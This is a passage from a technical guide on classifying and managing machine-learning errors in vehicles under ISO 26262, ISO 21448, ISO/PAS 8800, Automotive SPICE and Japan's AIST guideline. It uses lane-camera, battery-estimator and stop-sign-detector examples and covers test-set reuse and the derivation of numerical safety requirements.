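| What brings it out | The processor reads the cell | An image for which that layer matters | A wet road in low sun |
| Error | Tar reported as a marking | Tar reported as a marking | Tar reported as a marking |
| Effect on the vehicle | Steers towards the verge | Steers towards the verge | Steers towards the verge |
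| Standard | ISO 26262, tailored | ISO 26262, tailored | ISO 21448, extended |

The error is the same in every column, so a team cannot choose the standard by looking at the output. Classifying errors by their effect on safety is useful because not every error needs to be assigned to a safety standard. For example, a marking reported two centimetres out of place may have no effect on safety.

A root cause can also arise without a mistake by the developers. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists unforeseen changes in the operating environment alongside a lack of suitable training data. If a road authority starts sealing cracks with a shinier material, the camera may become less reliable even though neither the model nor the hardware has changed.

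The wording of these categories may change. ISO replaces all three with the single term "AI errors" in the scope of the planned ISO 8800 series, though a later part could still separate them by cause.

### Finding the cause of a wrong output

When a test driver reports that the car followed the tar, the team doesn't yet know which safety standard applies. If the car recorded the camera image, the team can narrow it down with a few comparisons.

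The engineers first check whether the image shows the road accurately. If it is frozen or distorted, the problem is in the camera or between the camera and the model. If the image is accurate, they run it through the original model on a development computer. A wrong output there points to the model, its training data or its requirements, because the vehicle's chip was not involved.

If the development computer gives the right answer, the engineers run the image again on the vehicle's computer and on a second unit of the same type. An error on both units suggests a conversion bug or another systematic software fault. An error on only the original unit suggests damaged hardware. If neither unit repeats the error, the cause is harder to confirm, but it may have been a brief disturbance or a timing problem.

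These comparisons only suggest where the fault lies. When a model is close to the boundary between two answers, a tiny, acceptable rounding difference on the vehicle's chip can change its answer. The chip then appears to be at fault, when the real weakness is the model's uncertainty about the image.

### What the early analyses found missing

ISO/PAS 8800 answers criticisms that began when ISO 26262 was still in its first edition. Rick Salay and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo went through that edition for *An Analysis of ISO 26262* and found five areas where machine learning did not fit. The contents of ISO/PAS 8800 give a fair idea of which gaps it tries to fill:

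| Gap found in 2017 | Response in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Hazards can arise without a malfunction, for instance when drivers become complacent | None, since hazard analysis is outside its scope; ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse |
| Machine learning has its own faults, such as those in a training set | Root cause classes (Clause 6.7), safety analysis of datasets (Clause 11) and of the AI system (Clause 13) |
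| A training set replaces the full specification that ISO 26262 assumes | Methods for deriving safety requirements (Clause 9) and dataset requirements (Clause 11) |
| A single "end-to-end" model can replace a whole architecture of separate parts | An example architecture (Clause 6.4) and help with identifying software units in neural networks (Annex F) |
| Many required software techniques only make sense for written code | Tailoring of ISO 26262 (Annex C) and test methods for AI (Clause 12) |

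Part 6 of ISO 26262 listed 75 software techniques, 34 of which applied to individual software units. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the unit-level techniques could not apply to a trained model. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which helps people read a program but has no counterpart in a network's weights. They suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique, in this case clarity, and let developers find another way to achieve it.

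Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is a gap analysis of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. It covers how to tailor Part 4 and Part 6 for machine learning. In the final draft, about six pages deal with Part 6 and roughly one with Part 4. A functional safety team can keep its existing process and use the annex to see where a trained model needs something different. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

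The gap on end-to-end models is the least settled. Salay and colleagues advised ISO to allow machine learning only inside components, because the internal structure of an end-to-end model can change arbitrarily with each retraining. ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so developers of end-to-end driving models can use it, but they will still struggle to show which part of the network fulfils which requirement.

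Some engineers worked within ISO 26262 instead of waiting for a new standard. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development*, assigned machine learning tasks to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, known as work products. For example, the rules for labelling images went into the software safety requirements, and the finished dataset became part of the software unit. The paper illustrates each assignment with a lane detector.

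Radlak and colleagues' hazard analysis includes a case in which a highway pilot misreads the lane "due to model limitations". They assign it an ISO 26262 safety goal of preventing the car from leaving its lane. Under ISO/PAS 8800, those limitations would fall under SOTIF instead. Radlak and colleagues also thought that writing the software safety requirements would be one of the hardest tasks, because too little was known about neural networks. They left pass and fail criteria out of their proposal. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety requirements, including metrics and thresholds, but each project still has to set its own values.

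The 2024 document also adds its own work products, listed at the end of each clause from 7 to 15. Besides the subjects in the table, these clauses cover safety management, assurance arguments, design measures, operation and confidence in development tools. A company that built its process on the 2019 mapping can probably keep most of the content but will have to file some of it differently.

### When ISO 21448 does not apply

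ISO 21448 covers functions whose safety depends on proper awareness of the situation, which the car gets from sensors and processing algorithms. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example outside this scope: an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 still applies to that unit.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, gives a more detailed example. It examines a neural network that estimates an electric car's state of charge, or how full the battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. In the worst case, the battery overheats uncontrollably. The most severe hazard the researchers consider is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

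Skoglund and colleagues surrounded the network with a "safety cage", a simple monitor without AI that checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, the other conventional parts and the vehicle function as a whole, while the network goes through a process tailored with ISO/PAS 8800. To work out which safety measures the network needed, they treated it as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, including values that are out of range, offset, oscillating or stuck at a plausible level. They assigned each of the standard's measures against these failures to either the monitor or the network.

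The arrangement is attractive because a simple monitor is much easier to develop to a high ASIL than a neural network. But it works fully only if the monitor can step in whenever the network fails dangerously. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

#### What the fault tests found

The researchers then tested how corrupted inputs affect the network's estimates. They used an existing model that uses 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature for each estimate. The software scales every input to a range from 0 to 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. In each run, they forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or at 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, and compared the estimates with those from clean data. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, for a total of 372 combinations of input, bit and stuck value.

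Errors in the voltage affected the estimates most, followed by errors in the current and then the temperature. The effect also depended heavily on which bit was faulty, because some bits belong to the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest add finer detail. For example, forcing bit 11 to 1 turns an input of 0.4 into 1.6 but leaves 0.9 unchanged. The fault therefore disturbed the voltage-based estimates only below about 44% charge, when the scaled voltage had fallen under 0.5.

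Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature values more than the voltage or current values, but the temperature faults changed the network's estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature less weight, so an engineer who considered only the size of the input errors would have protected the wrong signal first.

The tests support the case for checking inputs, but they don't establish that the estimator is safe. Skoglund and colleagues did not evaluate the monitor, and their dataset covered discharging, whereas the main hazard arises during charging. Their measures also give the size of an error but not whether the estimate is too high or too low, and only an underestimate leads to overcharging. The network is most sensitive to voltage, which the monitor also relies on, so a fault that occurs before the signal reaches either of them could cause errors in both.

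All the injected errors imitate malfunctions, which ISO 26262 already covers. But a network that had learned from fairly new cells could misjudge an old, cold battery even if every part worked as built. ISO 26262 would not cover that error because it excludes nominal performance, and ISO 21448 does not apply to this system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the error as an output insufficiency, using concepts from ISO 21448. Before ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, a team would have had to call the error a systematic fault or deal with it outside the automotive safety standards.

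### Cases on the border

Some errors are harder to place than a failed memory cell or a wet road:

| Case | Usual starting point | Circumstance that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in the model's weights | ISO 26262 | The company divides the work by part instead of by cause |
| A conversion bug on the way to the vehicle's chip | ISO 26262 | The loss of accuracy was an accepted effect of compression |
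| A rare pedestrian posture | ISO 21448, extended | The requirements named the posture and the team overlooked it |
| A changed camera lens | ISO 26262 | The new lens meets its specification |
| A mislabelled batch of training data | Both | The labellers followed their instructions |

A flipped bit is a hardware error, and standard remedies such as error-correcting memory work regardless of what the bits represent. Salay and colleagues likewise regard a neuron that randomly changes its connections as a conventional fault. Skoglund and colleagues place the whole trained model, including its weights, under ISO/PAS 8800 and the parts without AI under ISO 26262. A hardware team that reads this literally may leave protecting the weights to the AI team. Both approaches lead to ISO 26262 measures, but the safety plan should state which team applies them.

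A *conversion bug* is a systematic software fault. Engineers usually find one through back-to-back testing, feeding the same inputs to the training version and the vehicle version of the model and comparing the outputs. Radlak and colleagues assign this test to the software verification report. Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on the target execution environment, which includes an analysis of differences. Experts could disagree about the classification when the converter works correctly but the model still gets worse. For example, developers often store weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small chip, and this can make it worse at detecting faint markings. This is a fault if the two versions differ by more than the team specified. If the difference is within that limit but the vehicle version misses too many faint markings, the model has a performance insufficiency.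 The two are hard to tell apart if the team never set a limit.

In the *rare posture* example, a person crouching in the road to pick something up may look unlike anyone in a pedestrian detector's training images. If the detector misses them, the posture has triggered an output insufficiency, which falls under SOTIF. A functional safety engineer might object to that classification if the requirements listed crouching people and the team forgot to collect the images, because that is a development error. But nobody can list every posture. Salay and colleagues doubt that a pedestrian can be completely specified, although partial rules, such as a maximum height of nine feet, can help. Most misses will therefore fall under SOTIF, however careful the team is.

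Published sources disagree about which standard covers the *changed lens*. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware and calibration problems to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448, while Abbaspour and colleagues give drifting sensor calibration as an example of a functional insufficiency. The lens specification can help to decide. A lens that has shifted out of tolerance has a fault, and a supplier who switches lenses without telling the carmaker has broken the change process. However, a new lens that is within tolerance and approved by the carmaker might still bend straight lines slightly more at the edge of the image. A model that has only seen images from the old lens could then misplace the markings there. This would be an insufficiency of specification, because no part is defective and the model depends on a property of the lens that nobody wrote down.

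### The mislabelled batch

Suppose a labelling company marks the lanes in several thousand evening images. Its staff are supposed to leave out tar strips, but one shift misunderstands the instructions and marks the strips as lane paint. The training software runs correctly, and the model learns to classify bright tar in low sun as a lane marking.

There is a good case for calling this a systematic fault, because people made an error during development, the result departs from a written instruction, and the camera will repeat the mistake whenever the conditions return. Salay and colleagues list the training set as one place where faults specific to machine learning occur. Skoglund and colleagues also refer to systematic faults in AI design, and warn that the resulting hazards may become evident only under specific conditions.

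A SOTIF engineer can answer that nothing in the finished camera is broken. Its code is correct, its weights are the ones training produced, and its output is wrong only in particular conditions. A camera trained with perfect labels but too few evening images would behave the same way, so a tester who didn't know the camera's history couldn't tell the two apart.

Both descriptions are correct because one applies to the cause and the other to its effect. The misunderstanding is a process error, and it is the root cause of the tendency to mistake tar for paint, which is a performance insufficiency. The team must therefore address both.

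If the team treats the batch only as a process error, it will correct the labels, retrain the model and close the defect. Even with correct labels, there may be too few evening images, so the team also has to test whether the retrained model distinguishes tar from paint well enough to meet the acceptance criterion. If the hazard has a QM rating, ISO 26262 requires no safety measures against the fault, and the team may not run this test.

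If the team treats the problem only as an insufficiency, it will probably collect more evening images. These may improve the results, but the wrong labels will stay in the dataset and continue to cause errors in the model. The same shift may also have labelled images for other products, and nobody will check those images.

The most serious danger is that the labelling company also labelled the test images. If it made the same mistake there, a model that reports tar as paint will be scored as correct, and a corrected model will appear worse. Testing against those labels cannot reveal the error. A second set of labels helps only if it is independent. In the lane detector example from Radlak and colleagues, the safety analysis shows that the second set of annotations was just the first set shifted by a constant distance, so agreement between the two was not evidence that either was correct.

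The classification would change in two cases. First, every large dataset contains some wrong labels, and if the team has set a tolerable rate and the batch stays below it, the process has worked as planned and any remaining weakness is an insufficiency. Second, the labelling instructions may have been wrong. If they told the labellers to mark every bright line along the lane, the labellers did their job, and the error lies in the dataset's specification. An ISO 26262 engineer would call that a systematic fault in a requirement, and a SOTIF engineer would call it an insufficiency of specification. The practical answer is to record one root cause, link it to both analyses and close it only when the team has corrected the data and shown on independently labelled images that the camera no longer follows the tar.

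## What machine learning quality guidelines require

Machine learning quality guidelines require a team to write down what the data must contain, check the labels and keep the test images apart from the training images. They apply to any trained component, including one with a QM rating. This ordinary quality work is meant to prevent problems such as mislabelled batches of images, while the safety standards determine how the team has to respond when such a batch leads to an error. In the car industry, assessors check the quality work using the five machine learning processes of Automotive SPICE. The guideline from Japan's AIST covers the same work for all industries and puts more emphasis on the finished model.

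### How assessors rate a process

For each process, Automotive SPICE lists "base practices", the activities an assessor expects to find. The assessor gathers evidence from documents and interviews, then rates how far the process achieves its purpose:

| Rating | Meaning | Degree of achievement |
|---|---|---|
| N | Not achieved | 0 to 15% |
| P | Partially achieved | Over 15% and up to 50% |
| L | Largely achieved | Over 50% and up to 85% |
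| F | Fully achieved | Over 85% |

To reach capability level 1, a process needs an L or an F for its basic performance. Level 2 requires an F for performance and at least an L for both managing the work and controlling its results. Most assessments in the car industry go no higher than level 3, and VDA gives no rating rules for levels 4 and 5.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because no formula can convert documents into a figure such as "60% achieved". VDA's rating rules are meant to make assessors more consistent. Many of the rules cap the rating of a practice that has a particular weakness. An assessor who departs from a rule must justify this in the report.

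The current rules belong to version 4.1 of Automotive SPICE, which Harman's *Automotive SPICE 4.1* (2026) describes as a minor update. Harman, who works for the supplier Valeo and belongs to the VDA working group behind the model, counted about 300 comments on the March 2026 draft of the rating guidelines. The final edition, VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026), came out in July. The comments may have changed some of the rules, so a supplier that prepared with the March draft should check it against the final text.

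Machine learning is an optional part of an assessment. VDA recommends a fixed set of basic processes, such as project management, plus at least one "plug-in" for a technical field. The machine learning plug-in has four engineering processes (MLE.1 to MLE.4) and one for data management (SUP.11). A camera supplier could therefore show a carmaker good ratings from an assessment that covered only conventional software. The carmaker should check which plug-ins the assessment included.

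### Requirements, architecture and training

In *MLE.1*, requirements analysis, the team turns the software requirements for the trained part into machine learning requirements, some of which describe the data. For the lane camera, the software requirement might be to report the position of the lane markings, and a data requirement might be that at least a tenth of the images show wet roads. Under the March draft, the practice of specifying requirements can be rated no higher than P if the team leaves out data characteristics or requirements such as labelling quality.

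The team must also link the requirements to the work that follows. For a trained model, these links run through the data instead of the code. They connect the software requirement to the data requirement, then to the images and the test results. VDA QMC notes that links alone do not make the information consistent. For example, the database may link an image of a dry road to "wet road".

A supplier that develops only the model can work directly from its customer's requirements, but it then depends on the customer to mention everything that matters.

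In *MLE.2* (architecture), the team describes the model, the processing before and after it, and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the team chooses and training does not adjust. The description may cover the layers of a neural network but need not describe single neurons. If it omits elements necessary to train, deploy or test the model, assessors can rate the practice of developing the architecture no higher than P.

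Version 4.1 removes version 4.0's separate practice for resource consumption objectives, such as limits on memory and computing time. In the April preview of the model, VDA QMC mentions resource consumption only in a note, as an example of something to analyse. The March draft of the rating guidelines still requires such objectives for all resource-critical elements. The limits matter for the lane camera because a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that arrives late may no longer be correct. A carmaker should specify the time limit in its own requirements instead of relying on an assessor to ask for it.

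In *MLE.3*, training, the team selects images, trains the model and adjusts the hyperparameters until the model meets the criteria for ending the training. The team uses "validation" data to compare settings. Elsewhere in Automotive SPICE, validation means checking whether the finished product suits its users.

VDA treats repeated changes to the model or the data as a normal part of training. It also does not require a team to have separate training and validation sets from the start if the team's method works without them. In k-fold cross-validation, for example, the team divides the images into *k* parts and trains the model *k* times, each time holding back a different part for validation.

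### Testing the model

*MLE.4* covers model testing. The team first specifies the test scenarios, how often each one occurs in the test data, the expected result for each image and the criteria for passing. It then tests the model twice, once as trained and once in the form that will run in the car. The second test can reveal bugs introduced when the model was converted to that form.

A test scenario is a combination of data characteristics, such as sunny weather and a gravel road. Suppose the requirements for the lane camera distinguish four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five road surfaces. This gives 60 scenarios, so a set of 1,000 test images spread evenly over them has about 17 images for each. A model could fail on all 17 images of wet, tar-sealed roads in low sun, get 97% of the others right, and still meet a 95% accuracy requirement with an overall score of 95.4%.

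Automotive SPICE requires pass and fail criteria but doesn't require separate criteria for each scenario. VDA QMC suggests in a note looking for patterns among the failed images. This analysis would quickly reveal the problem with tar, but a team can skip it and still follow every practice.

### Why the test images must stay unseen

The most important rating rule for machine learning concerns the test data. If a team uses the test images to optimize the model or make major changes to it, the first practice of MLE.4, specifying a test approach, can be rated no higher than P. A test should measure how the model handles images it has not seen, and it can't do that if the team has used those images to develop the model.

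The effect can be large even if nobody trains on the test images. Suppose a team has 20 lane models that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and runs them all on the same 1,000 images. Each model should get about 950 images right, but chance will push some scores up and others down. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard deviations too high:

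95% + 1.87 × 0.69% ≈ 96.3%

The team would choose this model and report about 37 errors per 1,000 images, although it will make about 50 on new images of the same kind. The more models the team tries, the more flattering the best score becomes:

| Equally good models tried | Average best score on 1,000 images | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 95% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 95% |
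| 100 | 96.7% | 95% |

This matters for safety when the required score is slightly higher than the models' true accuracy. If the lane model has to reach 96%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has about an 8% chance of passing. With 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80%. If one passes, the safety team receives a test report that wrongly shows the camera meets the requirement.

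In practice, models trained on similar images share many of their errors, so their scores vary less and choosing the best adds less than the table suggests. But engineers often also look at the images the model got wrong, change the training to correct those errors and test again, which fits the model to those particular images. VDA warns that each such round leaks information about the test set into the model.

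The March draft does not define a "major" change, so a team that only picks the best of 20 finished models by test score could argue that it has changed nothing. The chosen model's score would still be inflated, so assessors should treat this kind of selection as optimization. The team can avoid the problem by choosing a model with the validation data and running only that model on the test images. If that model fails and needs more work, VDA expects the team to check whether the test set is still reliable, and the team may need new images.

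#### What the cap does to the rating

The cap applies to only one of the seven practices in MLE.4, so the process as a whole may still get an L and reach level 1. A simple average would even give it an F, because six practices at 100% and one at 50% average 93%. However, an F means the process has no significant weaknesses, and VDA says its downrating rules point to significant weaknesses. A careful assessor will therefore not give an F, so the process cannot reach level 2. A carmaker that sees only "level 1" for model testing should ask whether the reason was reuse of the test images.

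VDA tells assessors to check the change history of the documents they examine, and to disregard a document that first appeared shortly before the assessment unless there is a plausible reason. Assessors can detect reuse of test data in the same way. The records should show when the team finalized the test set and how many versions of the model it ran on those images.

### Managing the data

The training and test images come from a collection that the team manages under *SUP.11*. The team needs a system that records the status of each item, and it has to set data quality criteria and check that the data meet them. VDA QMC's examples of criteria include consistent labelling and completeness against the data requirements. The team also has to act against bias, for instance if most of the images come from one region.

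SUP.11 includes monitoring data sources for changes. VDA QMC recommends also monitoring the operational design domain, and notes that the requirements may have to change as a result. The camera team should learn of a new road material, such as the shinier crack sealant, through this monitoring.

A collection of driving images is usually too large for anyone to check every label, so teams review samples or use statistics. These methods are good at estimating the overall error rate but can miss an error that affects only one kind of image. Suppose 3,000 of 200,000 images have tar strips labelled as lane paint. A random sample of 200 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them and will include three on average, which is an error rate of 1.5%. If the team tolerates 2%, the data will probably pass, even though all of these errors train the model to make the same dangerous mistake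 of treating tar strips as lane paint. Reviewers therefore have to check what the wrong labels have in common as well as how many there are.

Companies often collect data centrally for many projects. An assessment covers only the data management that the assessed project needs, so a good rating for a lane camera project does not apply to the company's whole data collection.

### Reading the ratings together

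Assessors rate each process separately. Under VDA's general rules, a P or an N for the performance of one process is not a reason to lower the rating of another. Model testing (MLE.4) could therefore get an F for a careful, well-documented test even if the test used unreliable labels for which data management (SUP.11) got a P. Anyone who wants to rely on the MLE.4 rating has to read the SUP.11 rating too.

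Averaging can similarly hide a weak team. If several teams carry out the same process differently, assessors can rate each team's version as a separate "instance" and then combine the ratings, counting N as 0, P as 1, L as 2 and F as 3. In one of VDA's examples, an N with a weight of 30%, a P with 20% and an F with 50% give 1.7, which rounds to 2, an L. The combined process would reach level 1 even if the team with the N had trained the lane model. The weights may reflect each part's ISO 26262 risk class, but they can also reflect its share of revenue. Since the assessment report must include the rating of each instance, a carmaker can ask for the rating that applies to its camera.

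### AI as a tool for engineers and quality staff

The machine learning processes cover models that go into the car. VDA is also writing guidance on using AI as a tool, and the titles are easy to confuse.

The new edition of the rating guidelines has a chapter on AI assistance in development. Harman explains that AI engineering tools speed up development but add risks, and that the chapter helps assessors take those risks into account. If a supplier uses AI to label its images, the chapter is relevant to the labelling tool, and the labels have to meet the criteria under SUP.11.

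A separate volume, *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Methods*, covers the use of AI in quality work, such as sorting defect reports. In June, VDA QMC (2026) listed it as a draft open for comment until the end of that month and expected the final version in the fourth quarter. Following this volume may help a supplier get better at finding defects, but it is not evidence of the quality of the supplier's lane model.

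### The AIST guideline

AIST published the fourth edition of its machine learning quality management guideline, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 4 版*, in Japanese in December 2023. AIST lists the English translation as still to be published, so the third edition remains the latest in English.

The guideline separates three layers of quality. "Quality in use" is what the whole product should provide to its users, "external quality" is what the product needs from the trained component, and "internal quality" consists of properties that developers can measure or build in. In AIST's example from automated driving, the car should not hit obstacles in the conditions it is designed for, which is quality in use. The object recognition module must therefore recognize objects correctly in all expected weather and times of day, which is an external quality. To achieve this, the developers make sure the training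 data cover those situations, which is an internal quality.

The five external qualities are safety (or risk avoidance), AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. Oiwa (2023), in a conference paper on the guideline, describes external quality as an abstract guarantee that the producer has to establish. The team sets a level for each external quality that matters to its product, and these levels determine how strict the requirements for the internal qualities are. In Automotive SPICE, by contrast, the practices are the same whether the lane position goes to the steering or to a dashboard display.

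The third edition had nine internal qualities and the fourth has 14. Most of them have a rough counterpart in Automotive SPICE:

| Subject | Internal qualities in the fourth edition | Closest Automotive SPICE processes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and data design | Prior analysis of the problem's structure, analysis of the problem domain, data design | MLE.1 |
| Datasets | Coverage, uniformity, adequacy of the data, adequacy for each external quality | SUP.11, MLE.3, MLE.4 |
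| Trained model | Correctness, stability, adequacy for each external quality | MLE.3, MLE.4 |
| Program | Reliability, other aspects of reliability | Software engineering processes |
| Operation | Continuous monitoring and records, maintaining quality | Partly SUP.11 |

The last row shows a strength of the AIST guideline. AIST expects teams to plan for changes after the product goes into use, when the surroundings may drift away from the training data. It also considers changes in how people use the system. For example, if a carmaker first sells the lane camera for supervised driving and later wants to use it without supervision, the required quality level may rise. AIST says the team must change its quality targets at the same time as it changes how the system operates.

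#### How it relates to safety standards

AIST gives functional safety standards priority over its own guideline. For a system with strong functional safety requirements, developers first apply IEC 61508-1, part of the cross-industry standard on functional safety, or an equivalent standard, which for a car would be ISO 26262. The safety standard determines how safe the component has to be. The guideline then supplements and partly replaces the software methods in IEC 61508-3 where they do not suit machine learning.

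A supplier therefore can't substitute a safety level from the AIST guideline for an ASIL. ISO/PAS 8800 now supplements ISO 26262 in a similar way, so a car project will probably start with ISO/PAS 8800 and use the AIST guideline for its more detailed advice on data.

AIST wrote the guideline mainly for supervised learning, in which developers give the model the right answers. It can also help with some other methods if developers can label at least part of the test data, for instance by defining actions that a machine must never take. It does not cover problems for which developers cannot provide correct answers at all. The guideline would therefore only partly cover a planner that learns to drive by trial and error.

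AIST also limits the machine learning component by including processing before and after the model only if that processing depends on the model's settings. Correcting the image for lens shape counts as a separate part if engineers can specify it without reference to the model. Automotive SPICE includes processing before and after the model in the machine learning architecture, although VDA expects teams to develop conventional parts of it under the software processes. A contract that refers to both documents should state who tests the lens correction.

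AIST suggests that a customer can adapt the guideline to a product and make it part of the contract specification. A supplier can use it to estimate the work and the price. The guideline is voluntary. It does not replace a company's quality management system because it leaves out matters that ISO 9001 covers, such as the organization of responsibilities and resources.

### How ISO 26262 relies on quality management

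ISO 26262 calls for a quality management system because its safety measures depend on routine practices such as version control. Even a thorough test of an ASIL D function is of little use if the team tested an outdated version of the software. Events rated QM depend even more on quality management, because ISO 26262 adds no safety measures for them.

The machine learning processes are especially useful for components with a QM rating. An Automotive SPICE assessment with the machine learning plug-in checks whether the supplier kept its test images separate from its training images, while a general quality certificate shows only that the supplier controls its work.

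An example in clause 5.3.2 of ISO 26262 Part 8 also refers to evidence that a company complies with standards that support quality management. VDA cites this example and presents the hardware processes of Automotive SPICE as such evidence. It does not say the same about the machine learning processes. A supplier could reasonably offer its machine learning ratings for the same purpose, since they come from the same assessment model, but it should agree on this with the carmaker first.

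Clause 13 of ISO 26262 Part 8 covers the evaluation of individual hardware elements that a company buys for use in a safety-related product. According to VDA, this evaluation complements the Automotive SPICE hardware processes, and neither replaces the other. The same applies to a trained model. An assessor can confirm that the team tested the lane model properly, but someone still has to judge whether the results are good enough for steering.

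SIS's *SS 7740:2018* (2018), a Swedish standard, goes further in combining the two kinds of requirement. It extends some of the Automotive SPICE processes and adds others to include requirements from ISO 26262. It also lets assessors rate a process for a particular ASIL. A rating for a higher ASIL is valid for a lower one if the scope and context are the same, but not the other way round. However, the standard is based on version 2.5 of the Automotive SPICE assessment model and the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. It predates the machine learning processes, so a supplier can't simply use it to get an "ASIL B" rating for model training.

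### What the guidelines leave to the safety work

The lane camera team cannot use any of these documents to determine which errors are dangerous. MLE.1 starts from existing software requirements. If nobody thought of tar strips during the hazard analysis or the SOTIF analysis, the requirements will not cover them, and the team could link every requirement to its images and still be rated F (fully achieved). AIST comes somewhat closer because its process begins with a check of the safety functions and applicable standards and a review of risk scenarios, but it also relies on a separate standard for functional safety.

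The guidelines also do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Automotive SPICE requires a pass criterion for the model test, and a team can meet this requirement with a threshold of 95% or 99.99%. The right value depends on what happens in the car when the model is wrong, which the people who train the model may not know.

A good test score also does not establish how the vehicle will behave. A camera that processes 30 images a second and gets 5% of them wrong reports 5,400 wrong lane positions an hour. The lane-keeping function can smooth out isolated errors, but if 60 occur in a row on a wet bend, the car may follow the wrong line for two seconds. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the safety argument also needs evidence about the steering function, the driver and the road.

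The safety team can still use the quality process by putting its findings into the software requirements. For example, the SOTIF analysis might identify tar in low sun as a condition that can make the car leave its lane. If the software requirements name this condition and state how many errors the steering can tolerate, the camera team will have to collect suitable images, keep some of them for testing and show the results to the assessor. Without such a requirement, the team may never collect these images. VDA QMC mentions extra data sets for safety only in a note, as an option.

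## Setting and testing numerical safety requirements for the AI component

The safety team has to work out how many errors the steering can tolerate by starting from the harm people might suffer on the road and working back to the camera's images. Each step depends on assumptions about the car, the driver and the traffic. The team then needs a test that can show whether the model meets the resulting limit. For rare events, finding such a test can be harder than setting the limit.

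### From injuries to hazardous behaviour

A function's acceptance criterion might be a maximum number of injuries per kilometre. To argue that the function meets this criterion, the team sets a *validation target*, such as a distance to drive without an incident.

The criterion can come from accident statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from an example in ISO 21448 on automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so the example divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and requires that the system brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. This is strict, because unnecessary braking does not always cause a crash.

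An annex of ISO 21448 has a formula that takes the harmless cases into account:

tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P<sub>E</sub> × P<sub>C</sub> × P<sub>S</sub>)

P<sub>E</sub> is the probability that the behaviour happens in a situation where it can hurt someone, P<sub>C</sub> is the probability that nobody controls it in time, and P<sub>S</sub> is the probability that the result is as severe as the harm in the criterion.

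Suppose a carmaker tolerates one injury from lane departures per 100 million kilometres. Suppose also that a car leaving its lane has something to hit in 10% of cases, the driver fails to correct the steering in 20% of those, and half of the resulting crashes injure somebody. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, so a car may leave its lane at most once per million kilometres. If drivers turn out to fail in 40% of cases, the limit tightens to once per two million kilometres.

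Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, since low sun might both mislead the camera and slow the driver's reaction. Second, the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. In their example, ice falls from a truck and hits the car behind, either because that car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. Both cases count towards the same limit. Third, the probabilities depend on the system. A car that can drive itself only behind another vehicle will spend more time behind trucks, so a team can't simply reuse figures from an older product.

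### The stop-sign requirements

The next step is to derive a requirement for the model from the requirement for the vehicle's behaviour. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, does this for a detector that finds road signs in images from an automated vehicle's camera. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs expected in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. For example, if the limit is one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passes 50 stop signs in that distance, the detector may miss 2% of them.

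The camera sees each sign in many successive images, or frames. Hawkins therefore considers the frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs, the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. The result is three safety requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres.
- It must not report stop signs that do not exist, with a limit of 99% per frame.
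- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections is badly worded. The detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99%", which could be read as allowing it to report a false sign in 99% of frames. The sensible reading is that it must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, which keeps false detections below 1%.

Hawkins does not show how the 95% figure follows from the permissible number of misses. Readers cannot reconstruct the calculation from the use case, because it omits the frame rate and how errors in successive frames are related.

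### Why it matters how errors cluster

Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 10 frames a second. Comfortable braking takes up the last 32 metres, which leaves 48 metres, or about 34 frames, to detect the sign. Assume one detection is enough. If the detector misses 5% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 34 is 0.05<sup>34</sup>, which is practically zero.

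Errors in successive frames are not independent, though. The frames show nearly the same view, so a branch that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a detector finds 95% of signs in every frame and never finds the other 5%. It also meets the 95% requirement, but it misses 2.5 of the 50 signs, when only one miss is allowed.

The cases in between depend on how long a run of misses lasts. The table uses a simple model in which a run has the same chance of ending in every frame. Every detector in the table misses exactly 5% of frames.

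| Average run of misses | Chance of missing a whole sign | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 frame (independent errors) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 10 frames (1 second) | 0.15% | 0.08 |
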